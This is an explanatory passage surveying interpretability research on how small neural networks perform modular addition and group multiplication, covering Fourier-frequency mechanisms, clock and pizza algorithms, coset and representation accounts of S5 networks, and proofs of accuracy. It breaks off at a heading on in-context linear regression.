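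Any pattern on a circle of p points is a sum of sine and cosine waves, each completing a whole number of cycles around the circle. That number, k, is the wave's frequency. Shifting a wave by s places keeps its frequency the same and rotates the point (cos(2πkx/p), sin(2πkx/p)) by an angle of 2πks/p. A network can therefore store each number as a point on a circle and add numbers by adding their angles.

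The task also has a mirror symmetry, since replacing a, b and c with −a, −b and −c turns correct sums into other correct sums. Sines change sign under this flip and cosines don't, so if the scores have the mirror symmetry too, only cosines remain:

S(a, b, c) = Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The sum runs over frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 for odd p, because higher frequencies repeat the same values. It leaves out a constant that would raise every score equally. The symmetry doesn't determine the strengths α_k. If they are positive, the right answer gets the highest score, because every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero.

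### How many frequencies a network needs

Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, so that the right answer is 2, and set both strengths to 1.

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2.5 higher than every wrong one. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer still scores highest, but only about 0.69 higher than answers 1 and 3. Frequency 2 gives those two answers its lowest scores, so adding it widens the gap.

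The size of the lead affects the loss. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. In the example, the right answer gets a probability of 75% with both frequencies and 43% with frequency 1 alone. A network with only frequency 1 could raise that probability by multiplying all its scores by a large number, but that takes large weights, and training often includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights at every step.

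For p = 113, the right answer's lead over its closest rival is about 0.0015 with a single frequency and 56.5 with all 56, but a network can work with far fewer than 56. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number needed for a reasonable lead grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough at p = 113 to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every rival by more than a tenth of its own score. Squaring p, to 12,769, raises the number from six to ten. They also counted the frequencies in several kinds of trained network and found the same slow growth.

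### The frequencies in a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked for this structure in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. A transformer converts each input symbol into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attention layer then combines information from different positions, and a layer of ReLU units processes the result. The researchers set p = 113 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay. It soon memorised those pairs, but it began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump called grokking.

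Only six frequencies were significant in the trained embeddings, and the later layers made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five had equal strengths, the right answer would score about 2.4 higher than the next-best answer, more than 1,500 times the gap produced by one frequency.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds angles through the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

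and the matching one for sines, where w = 2πk/p. The final weights then combine the results with cos(wc) and sin(wc) to give cos(w(a + b − c)). The researchers found ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, that carried these values. A direction here means a weighted combination of hidden units. The ten directions accounted for almost all of the weights from the hidden layer to the scores, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the norm.

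They tested the explanation by replacing or removing parts of the network. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
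| Replace the scores with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

The sum of five cosines is a derived function of the kind described at the start. Symmetry determines its form, and the researchers fitted only the five strengths to the trained network's scores. The sum explains 95% of the variance in those 1.4 million scores and has a lower loss than the network itself, so the loss gap is negative. Apparently, the other 5% of the variance slightly raised the network's loss. Both losses are so close to zero that loss recovered would be about 100% in either case.

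The replacements in the hidden layer are better evidence of mechanism than a formula for the scores, although they leave most of the trained network in place. A successful replacement can't show whether the network has another way of solving the task, but it evidently has none, because removing the ten directions makes the loss worse than uniform guessing.

Nanda and colleagues used the same tests to follow the mechanism during training. After about 1,400 passes, the loss computed from only the key frequencies began to fall, while the ordinary loss on unseen pairs stayed high. The cosine mechanism developed gradually and was largely in place by about 9,400 passes. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised answers, and the loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly.

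### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down every weight of a network for this task. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. A hidden unit with frequency k has these weights, where w = 2πk/p as before:

- from input a: cos(wa + φ)
- from input b: cos(wb + ψ)
- to answer c: cos(wc + φ + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ shift the waves, and the builder draws them at random for each unit. The third phase must equal their sum.

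For inputs a and b, the unit adds two cosines and squares the total. The square contains the product 2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + ψ), which equals cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ). Multiplying the first of these terms by the output weight gives

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ).

The phases cancel in the term used to find the right answer, while every other term in the full expansion keeps a random phase. At the right answer, the useful terms from N hidden units all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to N. The other terms partly cancel, and their sum grows only like the square root of N. A wide enough network therefore gives the right answer for every pair, and Gromov found that accuracy rose with width until it reached 100%.

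Networks with the same design but trained weights reached 100% accuracy at smaller widths, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random phases do. The trained weights were otherwise much like the formula's. They were nearly periodic, and the third phase was generally close to the sum of the other two, especially when Gromov used AdamW, a more elaborate form of gradient descent. The trained weights also contained small amounts of other frequencies, which more data and longer training reduced.

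The phase comparison strengthens the case considerably, because nothing required gradient descent to find the same relation between phases. But it matches only the distribution of phases and doesn't pair each built unit with a trained one.

To compute (a + b)² mod p, Gromov changed the output weights to use a square root. Most squares have two roots. For p = 5, for example, sums of 2 and 3 both have the square 4. The formula allows for only one root, so the built network got about half the answers right. The trained network's scores had four lines of high values, while the built network's had only two because of the missing root.

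Gromov's algebra applies to squaring units, but he found numerically that the weights also work with ReLU at larger widths. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with ReLU, the chance of a correct prediction approaches 1 as the width grows. However, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that trained ReLU networks have input weights shaped like square waves, which jump between two values instead of rising and falling smoothly. The paper also compares networks built with square-wave and cosine input weights, using 40 random seeds and several widths. Square-wave weights gave the highest accuracy with ReLU at every width, and cosine weights did so with squaring units. Gromov's cosines are therefore enough to solve the task with ReLU, but they may not precisely describe what a ReLU network learns.

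### Exact solutions from a few units

Random phases cancel only on average, so Gromov's construction needs many hidden units. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) chose phases that cancel exactly. For example, three equal waves 120 degrees apart add up to zero at every point.

Tian also used squaring units and a squared-error loss. This loss depends on the weights only through certain sums over the hidden units. Each sum adds products of three numbers, which give the strength and phase of waves in a unit's weights. The loss reaches its minimum if the useful sums equal 1 and all others equal 0.

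He then defined two ways to combine small networks. "Adding" them places their hidden units side by side, which adds their sums. "Multiplying" them creates a hidden unit for every pair of units, one from each network, which multiplies their sums. Suppose a three-unit network makes some of the unwanted sums zero, and a two-unit network makes the rest zero. Their product has six units. All of its unwanted sums are zero, because zero times anything is zero, and its useful sums stay at 1.

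This gives an exact solution with six hidden units per frequency. A smaller version uses six units for one frequency and four for each of the others. For p = 23, the two solutions have 66 and 46 hidden units. The same algebra also produces a network that memorises the whole addition table with p² units, or 529 for p = 23. All three networks have the lowest possible loss, so loss alone is not enough to tell a network that adds angles from one that looks up answers.

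Tian therefore compared weights. He trained networks with p equal to 23, 71 and 127, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and searched each group for the factors his theory predicts. According to his summary, about 95% of the trained solutions match the constructions exactly. His detailed results are slightly weaker, since about 95% of the groups split into two factors with a small error, and about 98% of those had factors he had constructed.

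This is the closest match between built and trained weights in any of the work on modular addition described here. It holds for a favourable setting, with squaring units, squared error and 90% of the pairs available for training. The algebra also yields correct solutions that never appeared in the trained networks, so the symmetry and the task don't fully determine the weights. Training also affects which solutions appear. For example, it tends to produce small ones, which weight decay encourages. The four-unit type made up 47% of the factored groups at p = 23 and 83% at p = 127.

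### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that transformers can use two mechanisms for modular addition. Both start by placing the inputs a and b on a circle.

The "clock" is the method that Nanda and colleagues described. It multiplies values from a and b to add their angles, and the result is a point on the circle at the angle of a + b. The "pizza" averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, along the line halfway between the two angles, and the network has to double its angle to recover a + b. It can do so with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The scores for one frequency are

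clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 4 and 10 are opposite each other, as are 5 and 11. Both midpoints fall at the centre, so a pizza with only this circle cannot distinguish the two pairs, although their answers are 2 and 4. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. In the p = 5 example with both frequencies, the clock scores the correct answer 2.5 above the next highest for every pair. The pizza's margin is 2.5 when a equals b and about 1.12 otherwise, so it also gets every answer right.

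The two mechanisms also differ in symmetry. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer and the clock's scores unchanged, but it changes the pizza's scores because they depend on a − b. The derivation from shifts describes the clock exactly but the pizza only in part, because the pizza's final answers have the full symmetry of the task but its scores don't.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, which gives every input position the same weight and so cannot multiply values from a and b. Both learned the task, and the researchers used several measurements to tell them apart:

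| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a score's response to small changes in a's and b's embeddings | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept in the embeddings | 100% | 91.4% |

A pizza starts by averaging the two embeddings, so it should respond equally to changes in either. Distance irrelevance is near 0 when a − b determines the correct answer's score and near 1 when a − b has little influence. Both measurements suggest that the constant-attention network uses a pizza and the ordinary network uses a clock. When the researchers kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as expected from the formula.

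"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares both formulas with the constant-attention network's scores for each of three circles. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. If only the clock formula had been tested, 75% might have looked like decent support for it.

The researchers then varied attention gradually from constant to ordinary. Networks switched from pizza to clock over a fairly narrow range, and wider networks switched at settings closer to ordinary attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only about 34% had embeddings that met the researchers' strict test for circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

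### One mechanism or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two transformers learn different mechanisms. They studied the values that enter the ReLU units, before ReLU acts on them. In both kinds of network, these values closely follow

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

which is the sum inside Gromov's hidden units. It contains no product of a and b, so at this stage attention has not yet added the angles.

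A theorem describes the combined values of all units with the same frequency. If φ and ψ are always equal, the units' values form a flat disc, the same shape as the pizza's midpoints. If the phases are independent, the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock would give a circle with nothing inside it, which cannot occur under the theorem's assumptions.

They then downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published and examined one frequency group in each. In both groups, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the plot showed a disc. The clock network's units were also most active when a was close to b, which was supposed to be a sign of a pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

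The earlier measurements still show a real difference between the networks' scores. Both findings could be true if the networks take the same first step but their later weights use the result differently. For example, the later weights might cancel the dependence on a − b in one network and leave it in the other. Whether the networks then count as using one mechanism or two depends on how much detail the explanation has to cover.

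McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract description that covers both, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a sum mod 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, the sum must be 14. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only one fits both. A prime p has no smaller factors to divide by, but a unit of one frequency still responds to a limited set of candidate answers. Combining units of several frequencies singles out the right one.

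This description explains why a few frequencies are enough and why they need to differ. It is consistent with both the clock and pizza algorithms, so it doesn't determine which weights to use. A network built from it would test the general strategy, but the builder would have to choose the remaining details some other way.

### Which frequencies appear

The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its design. Gromov's trained networks use all of them, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either trainable embeddings or more hidden layers to a network like Gromov's makes it use only a few. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that helps explain why some networks use every frequency. Among two-layer networks with squaring units and enough width, those that give the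 right answer the largest possible lead, relative to the size of their weights, must use every frequency.

Chance appears to decide which frequency a unit learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a "lottery ticket" explanation, in which each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies and learns the one whose phases start closest to the required relation. This would explain why two training runs can reach the same accuracy with different frequencies. It would also mean that a builder who copies one network's frequencies is copying a result of that network's random starting weights.

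The training method also affects how many frequencies a network relies on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two networks trained with different learning rules at p = 31. The paper ranks frequencies by their strength in the first layer, then measures accuracy after keeping or removing the strongest ones. As a control, it does the same with random frequencies, averaged over 20 draws. Both networks relied on a small set of frequencies, but the set was larger under one learning rule than the other.

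Multiplication mod p shows why the choice of symmetry matters. Gromov's network could learn it, but he had no formula for the weights, and later researchers found that the trained weights seemed to use every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they seemed to because the analysis used waves suited to addition. For a prime p, the non-zero numbers also form a circle under multiplication, but in a different order. For p = 5, repeated doubling visits 1, 2, 4 and 3 and then returns to 1. Moving one place round this circle means multiplying by 2, so multiplying two numbers means adding their positions. Counting from zero, 3 is at position 3 and 4 is at position 2. The positions add up to 5, which is position 1 on a circle of four places, where the number is 2. This matches direct multiplication, since 3 × 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

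When written as waves on the reordered circle, the network's embeddings use only a few frequencies, and its hidden units separate cleanly by frequency, as they do for addition. The weights had looked disorderly only because earlier researchers tested them for the wrong group of transformations.

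## Group multiplication and two rival explanations

Modular addition is one example of combining two members of a group. Researchers have trained similar networks on other groups, most often S5, the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. Two teams studied nearly identical S5 networks and reached different explanations, each with good evidence. A third team then found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations and used it to prove how accurate some of the networks must be.

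A reordering moves the object in each place to a new place or leaves it where it is. The product ab means doing b and then a, and the order can change the result. With three objects, swapping those in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 moves the first object to place 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

As in modular addition, the network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols and scores every possible answer. Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then applies ReLU. The full table for S5 has 14,400 pairs of inputs.

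### Representations and cosets in S3

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every member g of a group, so that the matrices multiply as the members do: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). S3, the group of six reorderings of three objects, has a simple representation. If the objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each reordering is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 by 2 matrix can describe. The matrix for a 120-degree rotation has rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5), and multiplying it by itself gives the matrix for a 240-degree rotation.

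This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't contain a smaller one. A smaller one would need a line that all six matrices map onto itself. Each reflection maps its own mirror line onto itself, but the rotations move that line. S3 has two other irreducible representations, both made of single numbers. One assigns 1 to everything, and the "sign" representation assigns 1 to the rotations and −1 to the reflections. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to a representation by rotation matrices.

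Cosets come from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. In S3, the two reorderings that leave the first object in place, doing nothing and swapping places 2 and 3, form a subgroup. Multiplying each member of S3 by this subgroup's members on one side divides S3 into three blocks of two, called cosets, according to whether the first object ends up in place 1, 2 or 3. Multiplying on the other side gives a different division, according to which object ends up in place 1.

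### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve the task with representations. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each answer c the score

trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle representation, the identity has a trace of 2, the reflections 0 and the other rotations −1. The right answer therefore scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and two score −1.

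The S5 network examined in detail had 128 hidden units. The traces of two representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. These were the sign and the "standard" representation, whose 4 by 4 matrices are the five-object version of the triangle's. The weights from each input could have spanned 120 independent directions but spanned only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrix. Of the hidden units, 7 dealt only with the sign, 119 only with the standard representation, and 2 never activated.

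Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the entries of ρ(ab) from the hidden activations almost exactly. Removing the part of the activations that carried the standard matrix raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from uniform guessing. Replacing the hidden units with the matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. They reported the same pattern in two kinds of network trained on seven groups.

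That replacement starts from an already computed ρ(ab), so it doesn't test how the network does the multiplication. The explanation doesn't include a detailed account of how ReLU units multiply two matrices.

### Tracking cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and 100 on S6. They noticed that each input's contribution to a hidden unit took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could try every one on every unit. In more than 99% of units, sorting the inputs by coset reduced the variance, and in the vast majority of those the variance within each coset was almost zero.

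One unit helps determine whether ab moves the first object to place 5. This happens only if b moves the first object to some place and a then moves the object in that place to place 5. The unit's input from a is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place's object a moves to place 5. Its input from b is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where b moves the first object. The two inputs sum to zero if and only if these two places are the same.

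ReLU also makes this unit output zero for some mismatches, but a partner unit with reversed signs is active for those. If either unit is active, ab doesn't move the first object to place 5, and the output weights favour answers that don't move it there either. There are 25 such combinations of an object and a place, which are enough to identify any reordering of five objects. Other units use other subgroups, and every network had at least two units that tracked a permutation's sign.

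When Stander and colleagues removed the units that didn't fit this description, accuracy was unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 98% and 99% in the other two. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the weights store representation matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them.

Units tied to the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81%. For units tied only to related subgroups, the correlation was about zero, even though such units often used the same representation. This suggests that cosets describe the units' organisation better than representations alone do.

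### Why good performance did not settle the matter

The two explanations can predict the same scores. Suppose a network scores each answer c by counting the objects that ab and c move to the same place. In S3, the right answer matches ab on all three objects, three wrong answers match it on one, and the other two match it on none. Subtracting 1 from each count gives 2, 0 and −1, the traces of the triangle representation. The same holds for S5 and its standard representation, and Stander and colleagues proved that counts of shared cosets correlate with traces more generally.

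Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a classifier's probabilities, so a network built to multiply standard matrices and one built to count shared cosets would have exactly the same loss.

Stander and colleagues tried to settle the question by changing the networks and predicting what would happen. If the units work by cancellation, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should not hurt it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, since each unit would then respond to every mismatch. All three predictions were correct.

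Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks trained to add mod 53. A subgroup's size must divide the size of its group. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one that contains only zero, and so no useful cosets. The results went the same way:

| Change | Accuracy, S5 | Loss, S5 | Accuracy, mod 53 | Loss, mod 53 |
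|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Use absolute values | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

The tests could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them is weak evidence for it, because networks that cannot use cosets pass too.

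### The structure behind both explanations

Wu and colleagues began with the finding that each hidden unit uses a single representation and asked which combination of that representation's matrix entries the unit uses. They found that the weights contain a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. In S3, these could be the three arrows from the triangle's centre to its corners, since every rotation or reflection of the triangle moves each arrow onto one of the three. For the standard representation of S5, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In a network trained on S4, they formed the corners of a tetrahedron.

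The network has a hidden unit for every ordered pair of vectors (u, v), although several units may share the work of one pair. Apart from an overall scale, the unit has these weights:

- from input a: u·ρ(a)d
- from input b: −d·ρ(b)v
- to answer c: −u·ρ(c)v

The dot denotes the dot product of two vectors, a number that equals the cosine of the angle between them when both have length 1. The vector d is another direction, which all the units in the set share.

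For S3, this gives nine units. If d is chosen so that its products with the three arrows are 1, 0 and −1, any two inputs activate three units, with strengths 1, 2 and 1. Each of these units has an output weight of 0.5 at the right answer, because the arrows involved are 120 degrees apart and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The right answer scores 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, two wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1.

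In this example, the traces explain 80% of the variance in these scores, so a network can match the traces closely without computing them. A similar effect may account for part of the variance that the traces left unexplained in Chughtai and colleagues' S5 network.

Each weight is a combination of matrix entries, as in the matrix explanation. It also depends only on where the matrix sends one vector, and the group members whose matrices send that vector to the same place form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that a set of input weights has this form exactly when it has both properties, so each team had found part of the structure.

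Neither property is enough alone. For example, input weights of 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 are constant on cosets, just like 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. But the first set doesn't average to zero, so it mixes the standard representation with the one that assigns 1 to every group element. The coset explanation doesn't account for why trained networks avoid such mixtures or how the different units' weights fit together.

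The structure also makes the network equivariant in each input. Replacing a with ga changes the right answer from ab to gab, and the score of every answer c moves to gc. Replacing b with bh has the same effect on the other side. To see why, add up the scores over all pairs of vectors. Changing an input rearranges the vectors, but the sum still includes every pair, so it has the same terms in a different order. In symbols,

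S(ga, bh, gch) = S(a, b, c).

As in modular addition, the symmetry means that each score depends only on a single combination, here a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which equals the identity when c is the correct answer. For S5, 120 values therefore determine all 1,728,000 scores. Trained networks have the symmetry only approximately, and their design does not require it.

### From the explanation to a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by writing a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a trained network. The program receives the network's weights and a set of labels that assign each hidden unit a representation and a pair of vectors. It then takes four steps:

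1. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads the closest wrong answer in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so the program runs the idealised network only once instead of 14,400 times.
3. For each pair of inputs, it uses the differences between the two networks' weights to calculate the most by which the trained network's lead could be smaller.
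4. It counts the pairs for which the idealised lead is larger than this possible reduction.

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the differences in the weights could reduce that lead by at most 3. The trained network must then give the right answer, with a lead of at least 2. If the reduction could be as large as 6, the trained network might still be right, but the program doesn't count that pair. The trained network's accuracy is therefore at least the share of pairs that the program counts.

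The guarantee is valid even if the labels are wrong, because the program checks them against the weights. Wrong labels make the idealised network a poor match for the trained network, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy, usually to zero.

The researchers trained 100 networks on 40% of the S5 pairs. Running a network on every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were almost perfectly accurate. The proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These times leave out the search for the labels, which they sometimes had to repeat because the step that groups the vectors was unreliable.

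The second and a half that the proof saves matters only as a measure of the explanation. A program could always get an exact answer by trying every input without using the explanation, so a good guarantee is evidence for the explanation only if the program does less work than that. The work grows with the cube of the group's size for brute force and with the square for the proof, so the saving should increase for larger groups.

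Wu and colleagues also wrote a program based on the coset explanation. It guaranteed 0% for every network, because the possible error was much larger than the idealised network's lead. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, since it doesn't specify what the ReLU units do. They caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices. A better program based on cosets might have given a stronger guarantee.

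### The networks without a strong guarantee

Most of the guarantees were either close to 100% or exactly 0%. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 departed from the explanation, and all 45 had a guarantee of 0%. The other 55 seemed to fit and had an average guarantee of 91.7%, though ten of them fell short of 95%. The explanation may still be right for those ten, but the calculation may overestimate the possible error.

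The 45 networks that departed from the explanation did so in two ways. In some, the direction d varied from unit to unit, so the argument for equivariance fails. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had found a worse solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no unit. The researchers speculate that such a network approximates the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as one can estimate an area from a few strips.

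In all 100 networks, each unit nevertheless used one representation and responded to cosets, as the two earlier teams had described. A description can therefore be correct for every unit and still not explain how the network gets its answers. The proportion of unexplained networks was similar for S4, at 48%, but was 78% for A5, the group of 60 even reorderings of five objects.

### How a proof differs from a built network

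The idealised network is itself a built network, and Wu and colleagues also measured its loss. In the 55 cases that seemed to fit the explanation, its loss was always lower than the trained network's. The loss gap was therefore negative, and the explanation passes easily by that measure.

The proof adds a conclusion about the trained network itself. The program gives a high guarantee only if the trained weights are close enough to the explanation that the remaining differences cannot change most of the answers. If the trained weights were far from the explanation, the guarantee would not be high even if the built network had a perfect score.

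This strictness also makes the proof more likely to fail. The proof assumes that errors in different parts of the network combine unfavourably, but in practice many may cancel. Running a built network measures the errors' actual combined effect.

The guarantee also covers only accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of deriving a bound on the trained network's loss from it, and neither gave a meaningful one. Loss also depends on how far the right answer's score exceeds the others, so a proof of high accuracy doesn't imply that the loss gap is small.

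### Which representations a network learns

Networks trained on the same group don't all use the same representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 from different random starting weights. Most learned the sign and standard representations, some learned others, and none learned the largest, which uses 6 by 6 matrices. The networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation. The researchers had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but size can't explain this difference because both representations use 4 by 4 matrices.

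Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the sets of vectors. Multiplying by the sign turns some vectors around, so the smallest set that the matrices merely rearrange has ten vectors instead of five. A complete solution needs a unit for every pair of vectors:

| Representation of S5 | Matrix size | Smallest set of vectors | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First of size 5 | 5 | 6 | 36 |
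| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second of size 5 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Size 6 | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The sign representation needs only a couple of units. According to Wu and colleagues, ranking the representations by size of set gives the order in which the 50 networks favoured them. The match is good at the extremes but less precise in the middle of the table, where Chughtai and colleagues describe the three representations as about equally common. A complete solution for the largest representation would need 400 units, but the network they examined in detail had 128.

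*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proved that symmetry forces some networks to learn representations. The theorem applies to networks whose output stays the same when a group shifts the input.

A unit can take n complex numbers arranged in a circle as input, with one complex weight for each place. A complex number corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and multiplying two of them multiplies the arrows' lengths and adds their angles. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs the length of the total. Rotating all the weights by the same angle is the only change to them that keeps the output the same for every input. If shifting the input by one place also never changes the output, then shifting the weights must be equivalent to rotating them all by some angle, so each weight is the previous one turned by that angle. After n steps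 the weights return to the start, so the angle must be a whole number of turns divided by n. The weights therefore form a wave with a whole number of cycles, which is an irreducible representation of the group of shifts.

The theorem extends this to any finite group, where a unit's weights are matrices that must form an irreducible representation, up to a fixed linear change. If the weights of all the units together are also orthonormal, which roughly means that the units don't duplicate one another, the network contains every irreducible representation, and anyone can read the group's multiplication table from its weights. Here a symmetry of the function determines the form of the weights, which is unusual. The theorem applies to invariant networks and requires that the function determine the weights except for a rotation-like change at each unit. It doesn't directly cover the S5 networks,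 which have two inputs and are equivariant.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed training on group multiplication for networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU and that train on the complete table. They proved that, from almost any random start, each unit converges to one irreducible representation, paired with its complex conjugate if the two differ. The matrices that describe the unit's weights also become rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row, and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had measured the same relations in trained ReLU networks. The theorem treats each unit separately, so it does not cover the shared direction d or the complete set of pairs, which are relations between units.

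He and colleagues also prove a version of the lottery-ticket explanation of modular addition that covers every group in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The representation that is strongest in a unit at the start comes to dominate that unit. If the starting weights are uniformly random, every representation except the one that assigns 1 to every element is equally likely to dominate.

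For groups such as S5, no theorem yet gives the probability that training selects each set of representations, given the group, the network's width and the strength of weight decay. Levine (2026) includes finding one in a list of problems for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*, and says it would have to explain the tables of learned representations that Chughtai and colleagues published.

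## Linear regression learned from examples in the prompt

The networks for addition and group multiplication each learned one operation, which training stored in their weights. Large language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a model can often translate that word, although none of its weights change. Researchers call this in-context learning.

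Researchers often study how networks learn from examples in the prompt using linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each prompt contains n pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a list of d numbers and y_i is the dot product w·x_i, the sum of the products of matching entries. The prompt ends with a new input, x_new, and the network has to predict w·x_new. The list w is hidden and changes with each prompt, so the network can't memorise it and has to use the pairs. For example, if w = (2, −1), the pairs could be (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 1, and the right answer for the new input (0, 1) is −1.

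### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

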